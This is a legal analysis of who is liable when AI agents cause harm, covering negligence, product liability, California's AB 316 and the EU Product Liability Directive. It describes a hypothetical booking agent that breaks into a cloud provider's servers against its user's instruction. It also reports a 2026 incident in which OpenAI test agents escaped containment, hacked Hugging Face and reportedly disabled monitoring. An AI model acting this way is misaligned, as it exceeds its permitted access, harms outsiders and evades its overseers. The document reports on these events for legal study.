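To recover its $200,000, the partner company in act (c) will probably have to prove that the solar seller or the model provider was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. That leaves claims about how carefully a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system.

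The four elements of negligence are duty, breach, causation and remoteness. Remoteness limits damages to foreseeable kinds of loss. Negligence matters less for acts (a) and (b), where telemarketing and contract law usually offer better claims.

### A booking agent that breaks into a cloud provider

IMDA's working group applied negligence law to a hypothetical case that resembles act (c). Company Y sells a personal assistant that can operate a computer. Its customer Alice lets the assistant open a document, stored with cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and card details. She tells it to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. Y's terms make users responsible for whatever the assistant does and warn that it may act unexpectedly.

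Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document, and it breaks into Z's servers to get it. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. The agent writes in its reasoning that it would normally ask Alice before breaking in, but that she is asleep and the class may soon be full.

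The group discussed the case under Singapore law, whose basic rules on negligence resemble those of other common-law countries. The group's members included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as academics and lawyers in private practice. Its paper does not recommend any policy.

### Duty: who has to take care for whom

Unforeseen conduct causes the least trouble here, because the claimant only has to show that carelessness could foreseeably harm someone in the claimant's position. The group generally agreed that Z and its customers met this test. It was less sure about proximity, the closeness of relationship that Singapore law also requires. If Y owed Z a duty merely because Y's agent might attack any computer on the internet, Y would owe a duty to everyone. In favour of proximity, these companies intend their products for large-scale use, and customers expect them to fix security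 flaws. Some members also argued that the more control a company has over an agent, the more it should have potential victims in mind.

California starts from a broader rule that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the Civil Code. The partner would have difficulty there because it lost only money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income after a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of the area. The court makes an exception when the two sides have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), it allowed an airport restaurant to sue a contractor for taking too long over a renovation, even though the county had hired the contractor.

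If the partner had let the seller's software connect to its system, it could rely on this exception against the seller. But if a contract governs the connection, a court may tell the partner to sue on the contract instead. The provider has never dealt with the partner and may not know the partner exists, so the claim against the provider could fail at this first stage, before anyone has examined the model.

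### Breach: how much care is enough

The group asked what each party in Alice's case controlled and what reasonable care might have required of it:

| Party | What care could have required | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to follow instructions, add guardrails against illegal or harmful acts, disclose known gaps | Does not know what job the agent will do |
| Maker of the browser tool | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful | The tool worked as intended |
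| Company Y | Test whether the agent obeys instructions and avoids unsafe acts, let users approve its steps, disclose remaining risks | Y had already warned that the agent may act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, monitor it | Constant monitoring is a heavy burden for a non-technical user |
| Cloud provider Z | Standard cybersecurity, perhaps extra defences against agents | Z is a victim, but its own carelessness could reduce its claim |

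Members disagreed about the first row. Some thought a provider should have to address only general risks, such as hallucination and data leakage, because it cannot anticipate every customer's business. Others thought it should do more because nobody else has as much control over the model. On either view, the solar seller is responsible for the precautions specific to its own campaign, including limits on how much of the partner's system its agent can reach.

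US judges often weigh a precaution with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose the seller could have spent $2,000 to limit the agent to the few partner records it needed, which would have cut the risk of a $200,000 loss from 3% to 1%. The precaution would have saved an average of 2% × $200,000 = $4,000, so skipping it was careless. If it had cut the risk by only half a percentage point, it would have saved $1,000 on average, and the seller could reasonably have skipped it.

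Unforeseen conduct is hard to assess under the Hand formula because nobody had estimated P, the probability of harm. The court would have to work out what the seller knew, or could easily have learned, about how often agents get around restrictions.

Calo notes that negligence is harder to prove while norms for safe AI practice are still emerging. A company that did what its competitors did has a decent argument, but not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

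### Causation: whether care would have made a difference

The partner must also show that the loss would probably not have happened if the defendant had been careful. This can be surprisingly difficult when the failure is rare. Suppose that the seller skipped a comparison of the old and new models, and that the new one breaks into a connected system once in every 1,000 conversations in which it meets an obstacle. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing at least one in n test conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

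- 200 tests: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = about 18%
- 693 tests: 1 − 0.999⁶⁹³ = about 50%

A seller that skipped a 200-conversation test could therefore argue that the test would probably have missed the problem anyway. This argument is weaker for the provider, because it can run many thousands of tests. It is also weaker when the fault is common. If the updated model failed to record one in ten requests to stop, as it might have in act (a), 20 test calls would have had about an 88% chance of revealing the fault.

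Even when somebody's carelessness clearly mattered, it may be hard to tell whose, because the agent's behaviour depends on the model's training, the seller's prompt and the tools together. Some of IMDA's members thought a claimant would find it almost impossible to identify what went wrong inside a trained model. Others saw an ordinary problem of evidence, which courts could manage as they do in other technical cases. The best experiment would be to give the old and new models the same prompts and compare the results, but this becomes impossible once the provider has retired the old version, unless somebody saved its outputs.

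In Alice's case, the agent's written reasoning suggests that stricter instructions from her would have made no difference, since the agent disregarded the ones she gave. But a model generates such text the same way as its other output, so it may not accurately record how the model reached its decision.

A court may not need to look inside the model to infer negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car running a red light, where a judge could infer fault without seeing the underlying data. A court might draw a similar inference when an agent copies a partner's private records. But the inference is weaker against any one company, because the partner has shown only that someone in the chain of providers and deployers was probably careless.

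### Remoteness: what exactly somebody had to foresee

"Nobody could have foreseen this" can mean three different things, which the law treats differently. The leading case is *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords. Post Office workers had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy explored it with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him badly. The judges held the Post Office liable even though the explosion was a freak event, because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable.

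Applied to act (c), the distinction looks like this:

| What the company had to foresee | Where it matters | Act (c) |
|---|---|---|
| A risk of harm to someone like the partner | Duty | Probably foreseeable for the seller; less clearly for the provider |
| The type of harm | Remoteness | Depends on how broadly the court describes it |
| The manner in which it happened | Generally nowhere | Nobody foresaw it, but that is no defence |

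Much therefore depends on how a court describes the type of harm (the second row). The seller should have foreseen "financial loss to a business whose system the agent can reach", but has a better defence if the harm is "loss from the theft of contact records". Courts have no mechanical way to choose between such descriptions. In *Doughty v. Turner*, decided a year after *Hughes*, a worker was burned when a lid slipped into a vat of molten chemicals and the vat erupted. A splash was foreseeable and would also have burned him, but the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected his claim.

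IMDA's paper acknowledges that foreseeable harm can be hard to distinguish from unforeseeable harm. Its example is a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen financial losses, such as those from bad trades. The example is less convincing than it looks, because bad trades hurt the company's own customers rather than the strangers the agent stole from.

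Many US courts put the point differently and ask whether the harm came from the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless, so it matters which careless act the partner alleges. If the seller's only mistake was to skip a test of how the model records requests to stop, the theft did not come from the risk that made that mistake careless. The partner has a stronger argument if the seller gave the agent far more access than a sales call requires, because a careful company would have worried about misuse of that access.

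A provider's model does so many jobs that almost any type of harm is foreseeable somewhere, which makes it harder for the provider to argue that the harm was too remote. But the same breadth helps it argue that it owed the victim no duty of care, because its relationship with any particular victim is more distant.

### Whether unpredictability is itself foreseeable

Some members of IMDA's group wanted to set these distinctions aside. They argued that everyone in the industry knows agents do unexpected things, so everyone who develops, deploys or uses one foresees that risk and accepts it. The amount of freedom an agent has is also a choice. Company Y, for example, chose to give its assistant control of a web browser.

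The objection is that a company that foresees only "something bad" has not foreseen a type of harm. If an agent's general unpredictability were enough to make a harm foreseeable, remoteness would no longer limit claims about AI agents, and a company could owe damages for losses unrelated to what its agent does.

The first group has the better argument about act (c), where the type of harm is fairly ordinary. But even if a court fully accepted that argument, the partner would still have to name a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. A company can know that an agent will sometimes surprise it without knowing which safeguard to add, although that knowledge is a good reason to restrict the agent's access and keep monitoring it.

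An agent can therefore cause a loss even when every company has taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, the victim then gets nothing. IMDA's group left open whether that should remain the rule. It suggested looking at how clearly each company had disclosed the risks, who benefits from the agent, how reasonable it was to rely on it, and what insurance exists. Since a major incident at OpenAI in July 2026, lawmakers have proposed strict liability, which would move the loss to a company. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

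### The Hugging Face incident

In the July incident, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI announced it on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

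The most useful evidence for a negligence lawyer is a timeline that Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together from OpenAI's disclosures and a few other public documents:

- **26 May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet in ways the rules did not allow, but did not shut anything down.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
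- **5 July:** Another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- **10–13 July:** About 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face.
- **29 July:** OpenAI found the last copy of the models still running.

If this is right, the important decision was made on 7 July. By then, OpenAI had evidence that these particular agents were getting past their restrictions, so harm to an outsider was much easier to foresee than it had been in May. A court could find that decision careless without understanding why the agents behaved as they did.

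The timeline is limited as evidence because it covers a single incident and relies heavily on what the company under investigation chose to publish. One of the other documents, a report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, includes no assessment of how well the safeguards worked. The alerts that mattered are also easy to pick out in hindsight, and the timeline doesn't show how many false alarms staff were dealing with. It also doesn't show how often released models misbehave when customers use them, since OpenAI was running experimental models and had loosened its rules for some of the work.

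#### Investigations and lawsuits

A US Senate subcommittee, the FTC and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

On the same day, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

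California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

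None of these suits is a negligence claim by Hugging Face, so they may never produce a ruling on duty or remoteness. They also cannot show how a court would divide responsibility between a model provider and a deployer, because OpenAI both trained the models and ran the agents. In the solar case, the provider and the seller are separate companies, so the provider will blame the seller's permissions and the seller will blame the provider's update.

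#### The argument over "rogue" agents

News reports and some of OpenAI's critics have described the agents as "rogue". Nguyen and colleagues object that this word shifts the main focus of an investigation to the model's behaviour, when the focus should be the decisions of the people who set the model's goals and limits. They argue that investigators who accept the word may end up making OpenAI's defence for it. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, also dismisses "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

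They are right that the word doesn't settle any legal question, since a dog can be out of control and its owner also careless. But they go too far if they mean that the model's behaviour is irrelevant. Whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests depends partly on how predictable that behaviour was, and a court can't judge this without looking at the model. OpenAI's remark about other labs suggests that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but also that the danger was well known.

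### What published safety tests can prove

Providers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what problems they found. These cards can weaken a provider's defence in court. Suppose the card for the solar agent's updated model had reported that the model got around access restrictions in 2% of test tasks. The provider could no longer claim that such behaviour was unimaginable, and would have to explain what it had done about the problem.

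The card would also help the provider, because it contained a warning to customers. A seller that connects an agent to another company's system has good reason to read about this kind of problem first. The solar seller built its own agent, so a court would probably expect more of it than of a shop that bought one ready-made. The seller might reply that the tests involved programming tasks, not sales calls, and that it could not tell from the card what to change.

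A warning helps a deployer more when it is specific, and a general statement that agents can act unpredictably helps little. IMDA's paper suggests that providers could disclose gaps in how well a model follows instructions and how often it asks a human for confirmation. Some of the group also worried that each company would use a disclaimer to pass the risk on until it reached the user.

Broad predictions are even weaker evidence. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, relying heavily on the companies' own public warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". That estimate may support the nonprofits' demand for a court order against the industry,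 but it would do little to help the solar seller's partner, because nobody could infer from a forecast of catastrophe that a particular model might copy contact records.

California's complaint cites an October 2026 OpenAI report that the company's internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, and research from a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise, as Boone notes. These findings are relevant to whether a court should order changes now, but because both came after July, they do not prove what OpenAI knew then. US courts also generally refuse to treat later safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, so that companies are not afraid to make them.

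A provider tempted by all this to test less, or to publish less of what it finds, would be taking a risk. Skipping a test that a reasonable provider would have run is itself a breach, and a claimant can usually demand internal test results during a lawsuit even if the provider never published them.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It covers both the model provider and the solar seller.

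The bill's sponsor in the state assembly, Maggy Krell, was thinking mainly of chatbots. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes her on cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm. But the bill's wording does not limit it to consumers or to physical injury.

AB 316's clearest effect is on causation. A company that carelessly leaves a gate open can sometimes escape liability for a theft because the thief made an independent choice. Under AB 316, a company can't escape liability by arguing that its own AI agent made such a choice.

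The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The section still allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. Amendments in September 2025 clarified this point, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A defendant can also point to the fault of others, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The solar seller could therefore still blame the provider's update and try to reduce its own share of the damages.

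The ban on arguing that "the agent did this by itself" may be narrower than it sounds, because a defendant can still argue that no careful company would have expected an agent to do this. A good defence lawyer can build the permitted argument from the same facts as the forbidden one, so judges will have to distinguish the two.

AB 316 also doesn't give anyone a new claim. LASST's suit against OpenAI, for example, relies on a computer-crime law that covers a person who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking. Removing that defence does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, so LASST also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI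 Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI can reply that it did not know about Hugging Face. The partner in act (c) would have even more trouble proving knowledge, since nobody at the seller or the provider knew about the theft. In negligence, the partner only has to prove that the seller or the provider should have seen the danger.

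## Product liability in the United States: the model as a defective part

Under product liability, a victim would not have to prove that anyone at the model provider was careless, but would have to show that a company sold a defective product and that the defect caused an injury. US courts developed this rule for goods such as cars, power tools and water heaters. In the solar case, the product would be the model, a part that the seller bought from the provider and built into its agent.

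Acts (a), (b) and (c) injured nobody and damaged nothing, which is a serious problem for a product liability claim. To see how the rules work when someone is hurt, suppose instead that the agent phones a customer to sell her a battery, and she mentions that her solar panels have stopped working. The agent talks her through opening the inverter, the box that converts the panels' current for household use. She gets an electric shock and needs $100,000 of medical care.

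### Which kind of defect an unexpected action could be

US law recognises three kinds of defect:

| Defect | What is wrong with the product | In the inverter call |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | This item departs from its maker's own design | The provider's servers ran a corrupted copy of the model |
| Design | Every item is more dangerous than it needed to be | The model gives repair advice about live equipment without any safeguard |
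| Warning | The maker left out a warning that would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The provider knew of this tendency and did not tell deployers |

A claimant would benefit most from proving a manufacturing defect, because the manufacturer is liable even if it took care, but a model's unexpected actions fit that category badly. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and everyone who uses a given version of a model gets the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The copy that caused the harm is therefore normally the one the provider meant to release. A claimant could answer that the provider's real design is its published rules for the model's behaviour, and that any breach of them is a departure. That would make the provider strictly liable whenever its model broke a rule, which a court would probably be unwilling to accept. Herbosch's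 idea of treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect faces a similar difficulty, because the data shaped every copy.

A design defect is more plausible. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that training is largely an automated search by trial and error, so developers discover a model's weights more than they design them. A system prompt that tells the model to please the user at all costs is a design choice. It is harder to describe a dangerous tendency that way when the provider missed it because it tested too little, and asking a jury about "an alternative design" then in effect asks how much testing was enough. Defenders of product liability reply that choices about training data and testing can be evidence of a defective design. That seems right for the inverter call, where the claimant can name a missing safeguard, but less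 so when the complaint is that nobody was watching the logs.

Warnings raise a different problem because the customer who answers the phone never sees them. The provider can warn only the deployer, here the solar seller, so the injured customer would have to show that a better warning would have changed what the seller did. A specific sentence about dangerous repair advice in the model's documentation might defeat her claim.

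A claimant does not always have to identify the specific defect. If the steering of a new car locks on its first drive, a jury may infer that the car was defective. This malfunction rule seems well suited to unforeseen conduct, since nobody may be able to say what went wrong inside the model. But the claimant generally has to rule out other causes, including obvious ones such as the seller's prompt and tools. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule in negligence for models that do something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong.

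### Weighing the design against a safer one

Most US courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which lawyers call the risk-utility test. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. California's test is easier for claimants to meet. According to Ramakrishnan, the state's standard jury instruction requires the claimant to prove that the defendant made or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design.

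For the inverter call, the alternative might be a filter that recognises talk of electrical repairs and passes the call to a technician. Suppose the model handles a million calls a year to owners of solar panels, one call in 50,000 leads to an injury costing $100,000, and the filter would prevent nine in ten of these injuries:

- Injuries prevented: 1,000,000 ÷ 50,000 × 90% = 18
- Harm prevented: 18 × $100,000 = $1.8 million
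- Cost of running the filter: 1,000,000 × $0.02 = $20,000
- Cost of technicians: 30,000 transferred calls × $5 = $150,000

On these figures, spending $170,000 would prevent $1.8 million of harm, so the design without the filter looks defective. The provider could still argue that the filter delays replies that should take well under a second and blocks harmless questions about reading the display. It could also argue that the filter belongs in the solar seller's agent, not in a model that electricians use too.

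After an update, the claimant may be able to use the previous version of the model as the alternative design. If that version refused to give repair advice, a safer design was feasible, and the provider was already selling it. The provider would reply that the new version is better overall. The jury would then have to decide whether the provider could have made the improvement without introducing the new fault.

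The calculation resembles the Hand formula for negligence, and Ramakrishnan notes that this part of "strict" liability is close to negligence in practice. The two can differ when nobody foresaw the conduct. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court let juries use hindsight to decide whether a design carried "excessive preventable danger", so a provider may lose there even if it could not have known about the fault. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which many other states consult, limits the comparison to foreseeable risks.

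Some courts also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, argue that ChatGPT was not, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test would also help the solar customer, since few people expect a sales call to lead them to a live circuit.

A claimant can usually bring negligence and product claims together, but a weak product claim can undermine an otherwise good negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that if a car's design was not defective, the company could not have designed it negligently.

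### Whether a model is a product

All of this assumes that a model is a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property sold commercially, but other things, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), for example, the Sixth Circuit rejected product liability claims against makers of violent games and films that had allegedly led a teenager to kill.

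Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a man said that a driver hit him because Lyft's app had distracted her, and a Florida trial judge held that the app was a product. A Missouri appeals court treated the same company's app as a product in 2025. Two California courts split over social media platforms within weeks of each other in 2023. A state judge held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue, while a federal judge allowed product liability claims over particular features.

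Legislators could settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill described in Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. A European directive that applies from 9 December 2026 covers software.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important American ruling so far concerns a chatbot app called Character.AI. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's simulated characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

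In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. It held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also about the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and about characters that imitated human mannerisms. The court reasoned that these design choices had made the harmful conversations possible. It was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech.

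The distinction is hard to apply because much of a language model's design is visible only in the text it produces. An age check is separate from the conversation, but the mannerisms included stutters and sounds such as "Uhm", which are text like the rest of the model's output. The solar customer would blame the repair advice on a missing safeguard, while the provider would call the advice information.

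The distinction may cause less trouble for AI agents than for chatbots. When an agent uses a tool to copy a file or send a payment, the complaint is about what the software did, so nobody needs to decide whether its output was an idea.

*Garcia* is limited as a precedent because it comes from one trial judge, who had to assume that the allegations were true. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that the novelty of the technology "flummoxes the judge". No jury heard the case. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle it and several similar suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days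 to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

The suits against OpenAI may produce a more authoritative answer. In February 2026, a state court in San Francisco coordinated twelve of them, which include strict liability claims (National Law Review). There were 33 by 1 December (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The court's order is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026), but coordinating the cases does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a related suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which also includes a strict liability claim, but that ruling was about parallel proceedings (Daily Journal, 2026).

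Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, and their complaints mention "rogue" agents. However, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. That accusation does not depend on whether the model counts as a product.

Even a clear ruling that ChatGPT is a product would only partly resolve the solar case. OpenAI makes both the model and the app, so the courts hearing the ChatGPT cases need not decide when a provider is liable for a model that another company has built into its own agent. The court in *Garcia* did consider a supplier, because that case included claims against Google.

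### When the supplier of a part is liable

Under the component-parts rule, a supplier is liable if its part is defective and causes the harm. A supplier of a sound part is also liable if it substantially participated in building the part into the finished product in a way that made the product defective and caused the harm.

Garcia alleged that Character.AI's underlying model had begun at Google, where the app's founders used to work. The court said that if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public, Google had not supplied a part. But the court let the claim against Google proceed because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and had provided cloud computing without which the app could not have existed.

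The reliance on cloud computing is the weakest part of this reasoning. An app also needs electricity, but that doesn't mean the power company helped to design it. The court cited *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), in which a company had not substantially participated in fitting seats into a car, even though it had designed them with the carmaker. If the allegations were true, Google's close overall relationship with a company that its former engineers had founded set it apart from these suppliers.

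The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the sale of a defective product. This claim required actual knowledge and substantial assistance. For the first, she alleged that Google's own researchers had documented the dangers of its models, and for the second, that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. A model provider that sells everyone the same access on the same terms has a stronger defense against such a claim.

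#### A general-purpose model

Suppliers of versatile materials have usually avoided liability under the component-parts rule. In the 1980s, Vitek made jaw implants with Teflon from DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. In *In re TMJ Implants* (1996), the Eighth Circuit ruled for DuPont because Teflon is safe for many purposes and Vitek had chosen to use it in jaw implants.

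The solar customer would have to show that her accident was caused by a defect in the model rather than by how the seller used it. A useful check is whether the same fault appears in agents that other companies have built on the model. The model is a defective part if it talks people through opening live equipment whatever its instructions, but the fault lies with the seller's use of it if this happens only because the seller's prompt told it to solve every problem and never end a call.

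The voice platform could also be liable. Product liability extends to everyone in a defective product's commercial chain of distribution, including resellers that did not help make it. A platform that sells the model as part of its own package is easier to place in that chain than one that only connects to a model the customer has chosen.

#### A model fine-tuned with the provider's help

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular job. If the agent's seller fine-tunes the model with the provider's standard online tools, the provider has probably not participated in the design of the agent. Giving the seller general technical advice about the model probably does not count as participation either.

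The answer changes if the provider's engineers help decide how the model will behave in this particular job, by selecting the seller's best sales calls as training examples, rewarding the model for keeping customers on the line, and testing the finished agent before launch. If that training taught the agent to offer repair advice instead of ending the call, the provider could be liable even though the original model was sound. Under *Bearint*, working together is not enough by itself, so the customer would need emails or project records that tie the provider to the decision that caused the harm.

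#### An open-weight model the deployer altered

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change, the customer first has to show that the provider distributed it commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release arguably counts if the developer hopes to profit from it, for example by selling related services. A release with no commercial motive almost certainly does not count, so the customer would have to rely on negligence.

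The plaintiff must also show that the defect existed when the model left the provider. If the seller's training removed the safeguard against dangerous advice, the provider has a strong defence. Open models make it harder to divide responsibility among the companies involved, as Axios says, but they can make the facts easier to prove, because anyone can run the original and altered versions side by side if the seller has kept its copy.

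### The person called has bought nothing

Product liability applies to products that a company sells or otherwise distributes. The solar seller built its agent for its own use and has not sold or distributed it. Ramakrishnan gives a similar example, in which a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions, and he attacks his brother. The brother can sue for negligence, but he has no product liability claim because the developer never distributed the model.

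In the inverter call, this oddly means the customer may have a strict liability claim against the provider but not against the seller whose agent phoned her. She would have to sue the seller in negligence. The provider supplied its model commercially, and US courts generally let bystanders sue over defective products, so she need not have dealt with the provider. If the seller had bought a finished agent from a vendor, the vendor would also be in the chain of distribution.

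The provider could argue that it distributed no product, since the model stayed on its servers and the seller paid for a service. California courts have long applied strict liability to companies that rent out goods, which weakens the argument that a product must be transferred permanently. But a renter takes physical possession of the goods, and no settled rule covers access to a model over the internet.

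### Lost money is usually not enough

The Restatement makes sellers liable for "harm to persons or property", which usually excludes pure economic loss. The solar customer could still claim the wages she lost while in hospital, because they result from her injury.

The leading California case is *Seely v. White Motor* (1965). A haulier bought a truck that bounced violently on the road. He recovered his payments and lost profits under the maker's written warranty, but the court said that strict product liability would not have covered them. It reasoned that a maker can fairly be held liable for the injuries its product causes, but should not have to guarantee that the product will suit every buyer's business unless it has agreed to. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves.

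An outbound agent mostly talks and uses other software, so it will seldom cause the injury to person or property that product liability covers. The annoyance in act (a) is not such an injury. The position would be different if one of the calls had distracted a driver and caused a crash.

The distinction in *Garcia* would also be a problem for the 40 customers in act (b), because a false promise looks very much like an expression. They could argue that the model's tendency to invent facts is a design defect, but even if a court agreed, their loss would still be purely financial.

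*Garcia* poses no difficulty for the partner in act (c), because the agent acted rather than merely spoke. But the partner's $200,000 loss is also financial, since copying the records left the originals intact. If the agent had wiped them, the partner could argue that this was property damage, though courts disagree about whether electronic data counts as property. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care in negligence to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. Taking a partner's records without permission would be a good candidate for this wider duty, but no court has to follow the proposal.

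The same limit restricts the solar seller's own claims against the provider. If the seller pays $300,000 to the people in act (a) and blames the model update, its loss is a business loss from a part that did not work as hoped. The haulier in *Seely* was in a similar position, but had a written warranty.

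## European Union law after 9 December 2026

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product, a point on which American courts still disagree. It makes manufacturers pay for some kinds of harm that defects cause, however careful the manufacturers were. It replaces a directive from 1985. As a directive, it requires the EU's 27 member states to write its rules into their national law, and they may be neither stricter nor more lenient unless the text allows it.

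The inverter call, moved to Germany, illustrates how a claim would work. The solar seller's agent again talks a customer through opening live equipment, and the electric shock costs her €100,000 in treatment and lost wages.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

Software counts as a product whether it is on a device, in the cloud or supplied as a service, according to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles. The model provider therefore can't argue, as it might in the United States, that it sold no product because the model never left its servers.

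It could still argue that repair advice is information, which the same recital excludes, with media files and e-books as examples. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* (2021) that a newspaper was not a defective product, although it had printed health advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The agent's advice is also wrong and given in words, but a program produced it while running, and according to the recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". I think an agent that guides someone step by step is closer to running software than to a newspaper column, though the courts have yet to decide.

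A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

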